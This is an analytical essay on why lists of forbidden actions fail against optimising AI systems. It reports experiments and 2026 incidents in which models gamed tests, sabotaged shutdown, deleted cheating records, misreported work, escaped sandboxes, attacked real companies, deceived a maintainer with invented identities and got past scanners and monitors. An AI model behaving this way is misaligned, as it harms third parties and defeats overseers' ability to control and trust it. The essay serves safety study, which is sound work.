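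A hazard list is a product of ordinary paranoia. Its writers imagine ways that things could go wrong and block them, so the result is safe only if they have imagined all the ones that matter. The haulage company's rule against overdue inspections is one such block. The company could instead let the workshop book every inspection and give the scheduler only the lorries that have passed. It would then have to assume that the workshop does its job and that the scheduler cannot alter the workshop's records. Either assumption could be false, but the company can check both, whereas it cannot check that it has thought of everything.

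The dialogue includes an example from AI in which Yudkowsky had suggested measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. Somebody objected that a system was unlikely to improve that fast. Yudkowsky answered that the design should not depend on anyone's guess about speed, and that a system that improves by more than a set amount should stop until a programmer approves. The design then depends on the measurement working instead of on a forecast about AI. That is still a large assumption, but engineers can at least test it.

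The same reasoning leads security engineers to fix faults that look harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a response to Schneier from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes companies that sent emails with a return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have prevented this by working out what might arrive at that address or, without that insight, by refusing to use an address they did not control.

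Arbital mentions that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat every bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, however exotic. They can do this because a crash is easy to recognise. A language model routinely produces odd outputs, and its developers have no equally clear sign that it has left the range of behaviour they intended.

### Why security is harder than building a bridge

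Arbital compares the two tasks with a piece of logic. Bridge engineers have to find one design that stands up. Security engineers have to find a design against which every attack fails. If *d* is a design and *a* an attack, the bridge engineer needs

∃*d*: *d* stands,

and the security engineer needs

∃*d* ∀*a*: *a* fails against *d*.

The additional "for all" makes a good design harder to find and to recognise. A thousand failed attacks do not prove that a system is secure, because a single successful one would prove that it is not.

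Arbital offers this as a metaphor, and taken literally it is a little unfair to bridge engineers. A bridge has to survive every wind that blows on it, so its specification also contains a "for all". But because the weather does not look for the wind speed at which the deck starts to twist, engineers can design for the worst wind they expect in a thousand years and accept the small risk that remains. They could not accept that risk if an enemy controlled the wind, because the enemy would choose one the bridge could not survive.

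Yudkowsky's dialogue shows how large the difference can be. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them, which is one in 10²³⁰⁰, make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly run until the end of the universe without misbehaving. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one of the bad inputs.

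People are also poor judges of whether their own designs are secure. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented a cipher in college that seemed strong enough to defeat any government. Years afterwards, he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking. Arbital attributes mistakes like this to inventors not taking the attacker's point of view and instead picturing somebody who looks at the scrambled text and gives up.

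Extra precautions can make an attack easier. The makers of Enigma, the German cipher machine, added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for further scrambling. This meant the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which helped the code-breakers a great deal. Cryptographers now prefer designs simple enough that they can give mathematical reasons to think them hard to break. People who write hazard lists usually do the opposite, adding entries until the list looks thorough.

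The comparison with computer security rests on how maximisation works. It doesn't assume that the AI system is an adversary, and according to Arbital, a well-designed one would not be. Anyone who predicts that a system will reach a good result by maximising some score is claiming that every other result it could reach scores lower. This is another "for all" claim, and a designer can get it wrong even without an adversary. The claim is false whenever a harmful action scores higher than the safe ones, which is the situation premise 2 describes.

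Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book groups computer security with space probes and nuclear reactors as fields whose difficulties AI developers would face together. Probes and reactors are passive technologies, so two of the three fields involve no opponent. One difficulty with probes, for example, is that engineers cannot easily repair them after launch.

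### When the hazard is an opponent

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The model used an event tree, a diagram of the possible steps in an attack, from the first decision to the final consequences, with a probability for each branch. Experts supplied these probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choices.

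DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's committee reported in 2008 that random variables were appropriate for modelling natural disasters, but that treating terrorists' decisions purely as random variables was a fundamental problem, because terrorists observe the defences and choose accordingly. The analysis should therefore calculate the probability of each choice, but DHS had used those probabilities as inputs. The committee advised DHS not to use the model for decisions until it had corrected this and other faults, including mathematical errors and needless complexity.

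Five members of the committee explained the criticism in a short commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small figure, so the risk would have seemed insignificant. This illustration is weaker than the criticism behind it, because any scenario has a tiny probability if an analyst describes it in enough detail, whether it involves terrorists or an earthquake, and the remedy is to add up the scenarios. The more serious difficulty is that attackers favour scenarios with bad consequences and weak defences. In the formula for a plant's remaining risk,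 *p*ᵢ would then depend on both *c*ᵢ and *L*.

Gerald Brown, another of the five, took this further with Louis Anthony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker chooses the third. As a result of the ranking, the attacks that the experts considered most likely have a probability of zero.

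An attacker can also make the defender's analysis wrong without having seen it. Suppose attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. The defender has enough money to reduce the toll of one attack to 100,000, or of each to 200,000. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender spends the whole budget on B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and switch to A in the 40 per cent of cases where it would not. Defending only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 576,000 if the defender splits the budget.

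An AI agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different command is doing research of this kind. The developer's forecast of its behaviour depends on what the developer knew before the agent started. If the developer predicted that the agent would take the obvious route, and the agent finds that route closed, the forecast is no longer much use.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site when the threat is an opponent.

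For example, suppose a defender has 10 units of money to spend across two sites. An accident at site 1 would do 100 units of damage, and each unit of money spent there reduces the damage by 8. An accident at site 2 would do 80 units of damage, and each unit of money spent there reduces the damage by 4.

| Spending on sites 1 and 2 | Damage at site 1 | Damage at site 2 | Average, if chance picks either site equally | Result, if an opponent picks |
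|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 and 5 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A developer who spends the whole testing budget on the most probable hazards follows the policy in the top row. This policy is right if failures occur by chance, but it can be poor if the system finds a route the developer didn't test.

The committee proposed three ways to model the terrorists' choices. One turned the event tree into a decision tree in which terrorists pick the most damaging branch, another had attacker and defender move in turn, and the third used game theory. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its report, the committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. It called this a relatively inexpensive way for decision-makers to learn what they have overlooked. A red team finds weaknesses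 but doesn't show how to divide money among defences.

DHS (2008) rejected much of this in its response to a draft of the report. It argued that the alternatives assumed an unrealistically capable enemy who always knows which attack will do the most damage. It said that even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and that a realistic model would need data on how terrorists perceive those consequences, which nobody had. DHS added that its experts had already considered the terrorists' objectives when they estimated the probabilities.

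Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended event trees in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* as a way to break a very large set of scenarios into parts. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. The paper suggested that analysts estimate probabilities for the present defences, then estimate them again whenever the defences change. This is sensible if analysts can keep up. But Ezell and colleagues admitted that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, and they concluded that no single model is sufficient.

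Bioterrorist attacks have been too rare to show which side's methods predict better. DHS was probably right that a worst-case model exaggerates what real terrorists can work out. The same caution applies to AI, because assuming that a system will find the worst unlisted action is reasonable only if its search is strong enough (premise 5), and current models' search may often be too weak. But DHS's objection is about how well the opponent chooses, and an opponent who chooses imperfectly is still not choosing at random.

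### Pope's objection that training does not think back

Quintin Pope, who objected to treating a training score as a model's goal, also rejects the comparison with security. He argued in 2023 that most human activities are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is too unusual for anyone to rely on intuitions from another field. A more specific reason is that when developers train a model to have good values, there is usually no intelligence looking for flaws in their method. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, does not reason about how to defeat that method.

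Pope illustrates this with a success rate of 99 per cent. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, but a training method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time is very close to a solution, because gradient descent will not change to make the method less effective next time. Even if attackers do not adapt, a defence that stops each of 500 independent attempts with a probability of 99 per cent has only a 0.7 per cent chance of stopping them all, whereas a developer who trains one model needs the method to work only once.

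Users do attack AI systems after release, and Pope agrees that this part of the problem resembles computer security. But ChatGPT was not trying to break its own rules, and it did not steer ordinary conversations towards situations where it could. An AI can also have good values without being able to resist every attack. Starvation or extreme pain could make almost anyone behave badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could do the same. Pope also thinks a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children.

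Pope makes one exception for a badly misaligned AI, which would reason against its developers, who would then need the security mindset. But Pope does not think the possibility of creating such a system later turns today's research on training into a contest with an adversary.

### Optimisation without an enemy

One reply is that training is itself adversarial, even though gradient descent has no intentions. It searches for programs that score well on the objective and data the developers chose. If a program that exploits a mistake in the scoring is easier to reach than one that does the task properly, training may well produce it. Developers therefore need to examine their objectives and data as a security engineer would, before any hostile system exists. Pope answers that developers have made enormous progress on this problem, because large pretrained models already generalise well from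 limited instructions and so are less likely to settle on a shortcut.

Yudkowsky anticipates the dispute in his dialogue. When the philanthropist concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be cleverer than the programmer, the security professional calls this almost right but says that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. A process that selects strongly for a particular outcome pushes the system into states it would not reach by accident. Garrabrant makes the same point in *Optimization Amplifies*.

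Garrabrant compares scientists, who are good at establishing that something is nearly always true, with mathematicians, who can tell the difference between 99.99 per cent and 100 per cent. The scientist's standard is normally good enough when there is no strong optimisation. When there is, developers may need the mathematician's precision just to get a roughly right result, because the search can end up in the remaining 0.01 per cent.

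Pope's own figure shows how this can happen without an opponent. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 99 have good values and one has learned to exploit a flaw in the score. If the developer releases one at random, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the bad one. If the developer releases the model with the highest score, and exploiting the flaw raises the score, the bad one is almost certain to be chosen. The training method is just as good in both cases, and gradient descent has not adapted to anything. The developer could avoid this by choosing with a different test that does not share the flaw.

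Pope's objection is therefore strongest against the idea that training resists whatever developers do. If that idea were true, a method's past success would be almost no evidence that it will work again. The objection is weaker as a defence of hazard lists, because they often have to restrain a finished system that runs its own search, such as the haulage scheduler.

The two sides also agree more than their argument suggests. Pope wants training methods that do not create hostile intelligences, and acknowledges that Yudkowsky wants this too but considers it much harder. The dialogue advises developers never to run a search that would hurt them if it found something, rather than try to ensure that it finds nothing. *useful does not mean secure* interprets this as advice never to build a powerful adversarial optimiser in any context. On this view, even a good list of forbidden actions is a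 poor main defence, because it leaves the search for harmful actions running.

### Reports of failure and the missing successes

Security researchers build their reputations by breaking systems. Arbital quotes Schneier's advice that anyone who vouches for a system's security should show what they have broken. Pope thinks this standard works because everyone can see whether an attack on a computer system has succeeded. In AI alignment there is often no equally clear sign, so being good at describing how a proposal could fail may not show much understanding of whether it will.

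*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* makes a related complaint, that people who worry about AI have adopted the suspicion of security professionals but not their standard of proof. In computer security, researchers get credit for a flaw after demonstrating it. According to the essay, hardly anyone had demonstrated the failures proposed for AI, except in toy examples of systems that exploited their instructions or learned the wrong goal. This was a fair challenge when demonstrations were few, but it has less force since the break-in at Hugging Face.

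Another objection is that a culture devoted to finding failures can lead readers to overestimate the risk, because people share evidence that a system is dangerous but seldom report when it behaved well. If 1,000 people try to make a model misbehave and only the 10 who succeed publish their results, the method of attack will appear to work every time.

Leaving out the other 990 attempts does little harm to a security assessment, since any attacker can copy one of the 10. Even all 1,000 attempts are of little use for estimating how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because ordinary users are not trying to make it fail. A model that searches for its own ways to finish a task falls somewhere between these two cases. The risk depends on how often its search would find one of those 10 failures, or an undiscovered one, and on whether that failure would help it finish the task.

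## Experiments and incidents in which models worked around constraints

For a long time, the evidence that AI systems get around constraints came mainly from toy settings such as the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Since 2025, researchers have given language models tasks with a rule or barrier in the way and counted how often the models cheated. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government were testing attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people.

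### Tests designed to see whether models cheat

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so they could try to interfere with it. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in about 37 per cent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11 per cent, although nobody had suggested it. GPT-4o, an older kind of model, tried only after the researchers told it that normal play would not work. The instructions did not forbid interference, so the models broke no stated rule.

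*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating more directly. It takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the automatic tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass these tests, so researchers can count every pass as cheating without guessing at the model's motives. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of altered tasks. Models cheated much less when the prompt told them to stop and report a conflict.

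Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, looked for it in tasks that were not designed to provoke it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a small set of AI research tasks, including every attempt at one of them, but in only 0.7 per cent of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which METR thought might explain part of the difference. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so it had probably not misunderstood the request.

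Palisade also paid members of the public for examples. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine winners among 295 entries, which were tested on an agent built on o3. One prompt asked the agent to solve a puzzle by hand and forbade it to write a program. The agent wrote one anyway, and when the game recorded that it had cheated, it tried to delete the record. It could have obeyed the rule and finished within its limit of 20 steps, since the solution takes 255 moves and the agent could submit 25 per step, which would have taken 11 steps.

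In another winning entry, the agent had to produce a financial audit that would pass an automatic checker. The checker required at least five anomalies, but only two transactions were anomalous under the definition supplied. The agent loosened the definition and edited the total in the report. Afterwards it said that it had completed the task and refused to explain how.

Contributors to the bounty could keep adjusting an entry until the agent misbehaved, so its results are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Turtayev and colleagues also cite an experiment in which o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

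### Training on tasks that reward cheating

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Each task, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to exploit flawed scoring in training then looks for flaws elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) summarises the results of an experiment in which the company trained an Opus-class model on 80 existing environments that were open to reward hacking. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited.

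Anthropic then put the trained model through simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents. A second language model simulated the result of every action, so no real systems could be affected. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack simulated systems belonging to the company and others. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat.

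Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most informative because the two versions differ only in the extra training. Training that rewarded loopholes in 80 environments had produced a model that looked for new loopholes in unfamiliar situations.

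Flawed environments make up a much smaller share of an ordinary training run, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary training. But they are not rare. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for reward hacks, broken tasks or configuration mistakes, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

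A habit that a model learns in one training environment can also spread well beyond it. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", including on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

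OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real training run in which the model became more likely over time to search for hidden files or evaluation code, inspect system settings and probe the limits of its tools. The training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI also found that an agent tasked with recreating a software package had exploited an unknown flaw in its test interface to copy the original. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was allowed and concluded that it just needed to solve the task.

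### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that could work by itself for very long periods and that some OpenAI staff used under monitoring. The same model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Earlier models often failed to get around a restriction because they would stop and return to the user when they met one. This model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated computing environment that was supposed to contain it.

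In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible and told it to post the results only to an internal chat channel. The benchmark's own instructions said to submit results to a public website. The model followed those instructions, although the sandbox blocked outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its result. Earlier models had also tried to post, but found no weakness and dropped that part of the task.

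The result was good, and other participants had copied the method before OpenAI could withdraw it. Posting it did little harm. The case is still fairly strong evidence of persistence, because earlier models faced the same barrier and only the new one got past it. It is weaker evidence that the model defied its users, because the model had received two conflicting instructions.

In another, unambiguous case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to recover them. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way to keep the scanner from recognising what it was doing. It wrote that this was the purpose, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user. A reviewer who saw any one step alone might have found it acceptable.

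OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured these failures. Many of its controls judged one action at a time, and its tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

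The company concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", which is very close to the argument about hazard lists. Its replay tested the new safeguards against known failures, so it could not show how well they would handle an unfamiliar one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day its investigators linked suspicious activity on its own network to a break-in at Hugging Face. The activity came from an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model working with tools) must exploit a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

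The agents had been getting around both restrictions since May. While OpenAI was training several new research models, agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared service, and then a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know what it meant. In early July the agents' heavy use made the service fail. The security team blocked one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board and found a new way onto the internet.

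This only partly resembles the cycle of patches that Arbital describes, because the security team was dealing with an outage and a security weakness and had not recognised the behaviour it needed to stop. The episode shows that capable agents can replace a lost route within days. It is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to a ban designed with the message board in mind.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks began to share discoveries and divide the work. They looked for solutions on other companies' systems and, starting on 10 July, broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after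 Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

Most of the agents had obtained the answers by cheating days earlier. They kept going because they had read the public version of ExploitGym's grading code and believed that the grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Premise 2 of the argument, that some harmful actions serve the objective better than the safe ones, therefore needs a small correction. A harmful action only has to seem better to the system, and a mistaken belief about the scoring can make it seem so.

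Some agents declined to take part. A few described the activity as unethical and left. Others objected to particular tactics or took steps to stop a transfer of private data. One agent reasoned that the user had not asked it to attack Hugging Face and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". It treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to approve the attack.

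OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but it failed because the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in a service that they could use from inside. The company also had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The evaluation also ran without the safeguards used on OpenAI's public products, because it was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

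METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published their own 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research says the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not set out to confirm its claims. The claims about what OpenAI noticed in May and what its monitors would have caught therefore come only from OpenAI.

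### Attacks from exercises that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on. Anthropic described the cases in a September assessment.

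| Model | Runs | What it did | How it interpreted the evidence that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
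| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to defeat a barrier. Their prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and the statement that there was no internet access was a false description of the environment, not a rule against using the internet. Anthropic has since asked its partners to write such limits as instructions, for example "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

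When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to have attacked real targets thinking they were simulated. By September Anthropic considered this too generous, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

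The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of individual actions without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the model was during the incident. This suggests that the results were clear enough and that the model's involvement in the task affected how it interpreted them. But having long believed that the systems were simulated could have had the same effect on a model with no stake in the answer, so the experiments do not settle why the interpretation was biased.

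Anthropic also edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from points within the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is the strongest evidence that the model was reckless. If it had attacked only because it sincerely believed the environment was simulated, it should have become more careful as that belief weakened.

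Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model stopped on its own in the original run, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Biased reasoning also makes a model harder to monitor, because it can mislead a developer who relies on reading it. Anthropic tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on the incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

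Anthropic said that it had not anticipated these incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added one, but expects other gaps to remain. It denied that the incidents represented a new kind of misalignment. It had already reported milder examples of both problems. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after earlier calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials.

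These two statements are compatible, since a developer can know about a tendency without foreseeing the situation that will bring it out. But the denial has a narrower basis than it may seem to. Anthropic supports it by noting that in each incident a single copy of the model was pursuing its assigned task and did not try to coordinate with other agents or evade oversight. This was true of the four cases in the September assessment, but an earlier British evaluation of Mythos 5 produced behaviour that fits the description less well.

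### False identities in a British evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks on which models practise attacks. The models ran with cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

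| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events. The agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

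One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind. In the British incident, then, Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done and worked with other copies of itself. Anthropic found neither behavior in its own four cases. Its September assessment expressly excluded the British incident, which the company examined in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October.

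AISI also investigated why the model behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. This supports Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning and makes it less likely that the bias is peculiar to one company's training.

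The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and did not break out of its sandbox. AISI had not told them to avoid targeting people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Its general security monitoring detected the activity, but AISI had no monitor that could follow the evaluation in real time and stop agents from acting outside its scope.

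This illustrates the premise that a list blocks only what it names. AISI had hoped that training would cover the unnamed cases. It apparently did in most runs, but it failed badly in a few.

### Smaller workarounds on ordinary websites

All of the 2026 break-ins happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where models have instructions to attack something. In October, Anthropic reported milder behaviour in other kinds of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories:

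- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that in one case Claude obtained vote totals that the state of Georgia normally sells. The totals were public information, and Claude did not access or change any voter registration records. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

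On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a form on a police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

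This is the simplest kind of incomplete list, but it is poor evidence that a system that searches for ways around constraints will find what a list omits. The model faced no obstacle and had no difficult goal that a false tip would have helped it reach. It apparently treated the form as one more thing to do on a web page, so the omission mattered much as it would for a passive technology. The other three categories fit the argument better because in each the model went past a limit to get something it needed.

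Anthropic found most of the cases through a review of old transcripts that began in July 2026. It first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins and only later for milder ones. Before that summer, it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The false tip went unnoticed for more than two months.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour occurred. The October cases show that the behaviour extends beyond hacking exercises, but without those figures they do not show how common it is. Anthropic says its new tools would have blocked every case it described, but it has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations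 until it has confirmed that the tools work reliably.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

In many of these cases, the model could not finish its task within bounds, or believed it could not. *ImpossibleBench* created this situation on purpose, and the financial audit in Palisade's bounty probably did so by accident. The link between being stuck and working around constraints is strongest in the Hugging Face incident. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so agents were more than 40 times as likely to bring up a given unsolved task as a given solved one. Some agents also turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort reasoning.

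Models seem more likely to work around constraints when a task is impossible, but they sometimes do so when it is possible. In AISI's evaluation, setup mistakes led the agent in some runs to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it does not accept this as a full explanation. In some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI's long-running model could also have obeyed its user by posting its results only to the internal channel.

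When no permitted action can succeed, any harmful action with some chance of success has a higher expected score than every safe one. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and everything else earns nothing. If cheating has a 5 per cent chance of producing a pass, its expected score is 0.05 points, while giving up scores zero. Adding entries to a list of forbidden actions may reduce the 5 per cent, but cheating will have the higher expected score until its chance of success is exactly zero.

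A developer can change this by giving credit for stopping. If a correct report that the task is impossible earns half a point, cheating scores better on average only if it succeeds more than half the time. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable in principle before they run it, and AISI is adding similar checks.

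Rewarding a model for stopping can also teach it to give up too soon. On a hard but solvable task, a model with a 40 per cent chance of solving it honestly would earn an average of 0.4 points by trying. If the grader cannot tell that the task is solvable, the model can get 0.5 points by calling it impossible. Developers can avoid this where they know which tasks have solutions, but some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution.

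## The reply that current models show little such search

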